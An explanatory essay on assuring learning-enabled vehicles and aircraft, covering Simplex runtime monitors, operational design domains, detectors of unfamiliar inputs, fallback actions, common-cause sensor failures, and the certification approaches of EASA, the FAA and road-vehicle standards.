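1. In 0.1 seconds, the shuttle covers 1.0 metres and reaches 10.2 m/s.
2. While the brakes engage, it covers another 10.2 × 0.3, or about 3.1 metres.
3. Braking to a stop takes 10.2² / (2 × 5), or about 10.4 metres.
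4. The possible scanner error adds 0.5 metres.

The total is 15 metres. At this speed, the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge while the scanner reads more than 15 metres, and brakes otherwise. If the shuttle passed the previous check, the fallback can still stop it now, whatever the learned controller did in between.

The learned controller affects this calculation only through the motor's maximum acceleration, so the proof would still hold if a random number generator set the speed. The safety argument depends on the scanner, the monitor, the brakes and the switch between the controllers, all of which engineers can check by conventional methods. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a Simplex system does not need two controllers that can do the same job, so the fallback doesn't have to drive well.

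The argument assumes that the object stands still and was already on the guideway when it was 15 metres away. The shuttle will hit someone who steps out 8 metres ahead of it.

### Limiting where the controller operates

The 15-metre figure also depends on good braking. If ice limits braking to 2 m/s², the same calculation gives about 31 metres. The operator could use the longer distance all year, or keep the shuttle in its depot when the guideway may be icy. The second choice adds a condition to the shuttle's operational design domain, the written set of conditions in which a system is meant to work.

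Torens and Gupta (2025) list typical limits for learned components in aircraft, including altitude range, lighting, rain, snow, fog and a geographical boundary. A domain might also allow flights only between 10 am and 2 pm. Instruments can check most of these conditions during operation. Regulators can also make a domain legally binding. A draft California DMV rule would keep heavy autonomous trucks off local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, except to reach the domain in which they are meant to drive.

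EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, asks for two descriptions of operating conditions in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. One covers the whole system, and the other covers the learned component in more detail. The second description determines what data the developers collect for training and what the system monitors in service. The allowed range of one condition may depend on another, so a system might be approved for rain or dusk but not both together.

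Developers have not settled how detailed these descriptions should be. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) proposes building the domain for aviation from parameters and the kinds of data a model may receive, rather than from scenarios, as developers of road vehicles do. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applies a new procedure to an aircraft collision-avoidance system and obtains a more detailed description than earlier ones for the same use.

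A more detailed list of conditions helps, but it still leaves out most of what a camera sees. Eykholt and colleagues' stop sign with stickers could stand on a dry road in daylight, conditions that any reasonable domain would include. Testing every combination is also impractical, since ten conditions with five ranges each give nearly ten million combinations.

### Detecting unfamiliar pictures

To detect something like the altered stop sign, a system needs a component that examines the picture itself. A common method runs several networks and treats disagreement between them as a warning. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, note that the predictions sometimes vary little on an unfamiliar input, so the method misses it. This is likely to happen with adversarial examples that transfer between networks.

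A more recent detector checks for signs that the network has picked out the relevant content of a picture. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a vision transformer that locates a runway during an aircraft's approach. The researchers separated the transformer's internal numbers into recurring patterns, then classified each as content, if it was relevant to the task, or style. If a new picture produces too few content patterns, the system can discard the transformer's answer. This should catch a picture with no runway, but a road with similar markings might produce many of the same patterns.

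Detectors can also fail completely against an attacker who knows about them, as one did in Borji's experiments. That result is too pessimistic for ordinary surprises such as fog and fallen trees, which don't adapt to the detector. But engineers can test a detector only on the kinds of surprises they have thought to collect, and its response to other kinds is extrapolation too.

False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. Suppose it catches 95% of unfamiliar pictures and wrongly flags 1% of familiar ones. At ten pictures a second, that makes about six false alarms a minute. The system could wait for five flagged pictures in a row before reacting, which takes about half a second. But successive pictures are nearly identical, so a detector that misses a flooded underpass in one picture will probably miss it in the next. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US workshop, adds that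 monitors have no correct answers to check against during operation.

None of this endangers people in front of the shuttle, because its monitor doesn't use the camera. If the learned controller misreads a picture, the ride gets worse, but the scanner still triggers the brakes. A detector of unfamiliar pictures becomes essential only when the safety argument depends on the camera system's output.

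### A safe action, and time to take it

The shuttle always has a safe action because it can stop. An aircraft on final approach can't stop, so its usual fallback is to climb away and try again. Suppose it is descending at 3 m/s, needs two seconds to respond, and can then slow its descent at 1.5 m/s². It loses 6 metres before it responds and another 3 before it starts to climb. Below 9 metres, which is the last three seconds of the approach, it will touch the ground whichever controller is flying. During those seconds, its safety depends on whatever system is estimating the runway's position.

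Könighofer and colleagues say that a system that overrides a learned controller must recognise danger early enough to prevent it, decide in real time, and have a model of how the surroundings behave. These demands are hard to meet together. One method they describe uses the time between decisions to analyse the next few steps, but its computing time has no upper limit, so it suits only systems that can safely wait.

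Another method, by Fulton and Platzer, limits the learner to actions permitted by a strategy proven safe, as long as the surroundings behave as the proof assumes. Once they don't, the learner may choose potentially unsafe actions. This is reasonable, since the proof no longer identifies the safe actions, but it leaves the system without a guarantee in situations its designers did not foresee.

Even a simple fallback can require a lot of information. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a drone for inspecting underground mines, where satellite navigation doesn't work. If the drone loses its signal, it should retrace its path and land. To do this, it must track its position and avoid the walls. In the worst case, a mistake could cause a fire or an explosion.

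A fallback may also be wrong for the situation. Pulling over after a collision is normally sensible for a driverless car, but the Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco did so with a pedestrian underneath it. A command that is safe now can also use up energy needed for a later manoeuvre. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing safety filters for driving mostly check for collisions, road boundaries and a feasible fallback, and proposes also checking the remaining budget for the whole trip.

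### When sensors fail together

If the laser scanner misses a person, the monitor doesn't brake, so an engineer might add a radar. Suppose each sensor misses one person in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million. But suppose a tenth of each sensor's misses have a cause that affects both, such as heavy spray. Both then miss the same person about once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Reducing either sensor's other misses would hardly change this figure.

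Software makes failures with a shared cause more likely, because identical copies contain identical faults. *GURU* (2026), which applies the Simplex idea to teams of AI agents, cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where such faults are the main concern about simultaneous failures. The established defence is to use different designs, such as a laser and a radar, which work on different physical principles. But if the networks that interpret their signals both learned from recordings of the same roads, a kind of object missing from those recordings could make both fail.

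EASA's concept paper allows a developer to compensate for incomplete evidence about a network by monitoring its output and switching to a traditional backup. The safety requirements may include independence between the network and the backup, and the developer must still assess the safety of the whole system.

### What aviation authorities ask for

Engineers normally certify aircraft software by tracing every function to a written requirement. Learned functions don't fit this method because developers infer them from data instead of coding them from requirements (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025, *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*). EASA therefore asks for "learning assurance", in which the developer takes planned steps to find and correct errors in the learning process, and has to show that the result generalises and is robust enough for its purpose.

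EASA's concept paper lists generalisation to unseen data among the main challenges and warns that current technology may not meet some of the paper's objectives. EASA also limits what developers may submit. Aviation grades components from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. At first, EASA will accept no learned components at levels A or B, and it will accept only level D for models trained without labelled examples. The model must also be frozen at approval, so it can't keep learning in service.

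These terms come from Issue 2, from March 2024, and binding rules are still to come. EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the public comment period had closed in March, that EASA had not yet published its responses, and that a second proposal would adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. Issue 3 would add reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and operations in which the human is remote or absent.

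In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions for regulators to ask developers. They include what the system should not be used for, whether the evidence covers abnormal and rare conditions, and how the operator will notice if the data change after approval. The answers could show that the system's domain is poorly defined, but the questions don't set a numerical standard for behaviour outside the training data.

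The joint industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, has been delayed. Slides from August 2025 by the two bodies writing it, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), gave a target of June 2026, but EUROCAE now lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance is a plan for developing methods and sets no technical requirements. It separates systems that stop learning before approval from those that continue, and favours starting with lower-risk uses.

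### Rules for roads and the EU AI Act

Standards for road vehicles rely more on the developer's own argument. Under UL 4600, first published in 2020, the developer of an autonomous vehicle writes a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use. The standard sets no maximum crash rate. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the data, testing, monitoring and safety arguments for learned components of road vehicles. Both documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Their value depends heavily on whether the assessor challenges the argument, because a developer can write a well-organized safety case that omits a hazard such as a flooded underpass.

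United Nations regulators, who write vehicle rules that many countries adopt, are drafting a reference document on AI. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its planned topics include treating data as part of safety engineering, building confidence from several sources of evidence, and making assurance arguments.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate, but sets neither a perturbation budget nor a minimum robust accuracy. The article doesn't apply directly to aircraft or cars. Instead, the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes the rules for those sectors, and EASA responded for aviation with its 2025 proposal.

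A vehicle's controller needs more than resistance to adversarial examples. *Science of Safe AI* points out that researchers usually study small, bounded changes to an image, while the practical problem is rain, fog and changes to the scene itself. A network could have excellent accuracy under adversarial changes of up to 8/255 per pixel and still misread a wet road at night.

### What has been approved so far?

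PilotEye, from Daedalean and Avidyne, appears to be the aviation product that has come closest to approval. It uses cameras to look for gliders, birds and parachutes, and alerts the pilot. According to AIN (2025), the companies are aiming for level C, and the European and US authorities are working in parallel. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported that it was still in certification in October 2025. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* mentions that EASA's AI programme manager had expected that a traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026. No certificate seems to have been announced by early December.

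PilotEye is an easier case than a learned autopilot because it supplements existing equipment and the pilot's eyes, and the pilot decides how to respond to an alert. If it misses a glider, the pilot is in roughly the same position as without it, unless they have stopped looking outside. Bas Gouverneur of Daedalean told Scerri in a 2025 interview for the magazine *Vertical* that the company had worked out a certification method with both authorities. A certificate would be better evidence, since Daedalean has an interest in making this claim.

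Road authorities have allowed learned components for years, mainly by judging the whole vehicle. European approval tests for automatic emergency braking check whether a car brakes for standard targets on a track, whatever software recognises them. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several US cities under state permits that restrict their operation. The evidence for these approvals consists largely of tests and driving records.

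### From the guideway to the open road

These safeguards are adequate for the shuttle. Its monitor can brake for anything solid on the guideway, so nobody has to specify what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. Similar arguments work wherever instruments can measure the danger directly, as with a drone that must stay below a set altitude or a robot arm that must keep its distance from workers. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* offers some practical support for them. It describes a robot designed to grasp debris in space, for which researchers wrote 20 requirements and then deliberately introduced faults. Runtime monitors detected these faults. The tests also revealed problems with the physical hardware that had not appeared in simulation, which is a good reason to test the monitors on real equipment.

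Advisory systems such as PilotEye have a different justification. The evidence for them may be incomplete, but a failure has limited consequences because someone else is responsible for the decision. On this view, EASA's restriction to lower levels is sensible because it lets authorities gain experience before a learned component can cause a catastrophe by itself.

A car on a city street can't follow the shuttle's rule of braking for everything solid within 15 metres, because it constantly passes close to parked cars, oncoming traffic and people on the pavement. Its monitor has to tell a plastic bag from a child and predict whether the child will step into the road. Engineers use learned networks for this, so the monitor depends on the same kind of generalisation whose failures it is supposed to guard against. *Science of Safe AI* calls for new ways to certify systems in which perception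 and control are closely connected, and *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* considers the assurance of autonomous systems unresolved.

Part of this difficulty would remain without machine learning, since nobody could list every situation on an open road for a conventional program either. A radar that brakes for a large object directly ahead can prevent some crashes without recognising the object. But it can't detect a red light or interpret a police officer's gestures, and braking hard on a motorway may itself cause a crash. For now, the case for camera-based driving on open roads therefore depends on driving records and on judgements about how well they predict safety in new conditions. On this evidence, a fleet could well be safer than human drivers, but sceptics object that the safeguards give no independent reason to expect it to stay safe when conditions change.
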